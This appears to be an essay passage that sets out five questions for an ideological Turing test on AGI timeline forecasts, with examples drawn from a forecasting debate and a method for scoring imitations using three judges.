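1. What milestone are you forecasting, and by what years do you give it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance?
2. What evidence matters most to your forecast, and why does it lead to that date instead of one twenty years earlier or later?
3. Which of your opponents' claims do you accept, and where do you first disagree?
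4. What is the best objection to your view, and how do you answer it?
5. What could happen in the next year that would change your median, and by how much?

Benson-Tilsen would probably have failed the second question. The third guards against caricature, because someone imitating him would need to know that he expected AI to keep improving and to take over some jobs, but still doubted it was close to AGI.

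A reader of his exchange with Demski gave a good answer to the fifth question. The reader doubted short timelines because AI was bad at acting on its own, and said that time horizons of more than 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change his mind. By May 2026, METR's best 50% horizon had reached that range, but its best 80% horizon was well below it. The reader hadn't said which success rate he meant or which tasks counted as realistic. A better answer would have specified both in advance, because without them he and his opponents could still argue about whether his condition had been met.

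A tester can mark the answers by mixing the imitation with three genuine ones and asking three people who hold the view to pick out the fake. If the judges were only guessing, all three would pick it less than 2% of the time, or (1/4)³, so being caught by everyone is a clear failure. None of them would pick it 42% of the time, or (3/4)³, so fooling all three is only weak evidence of success. The judges should also say which answer gave the impostor away, since that is probably the part of the judges' case that the impostor still needs to learn.
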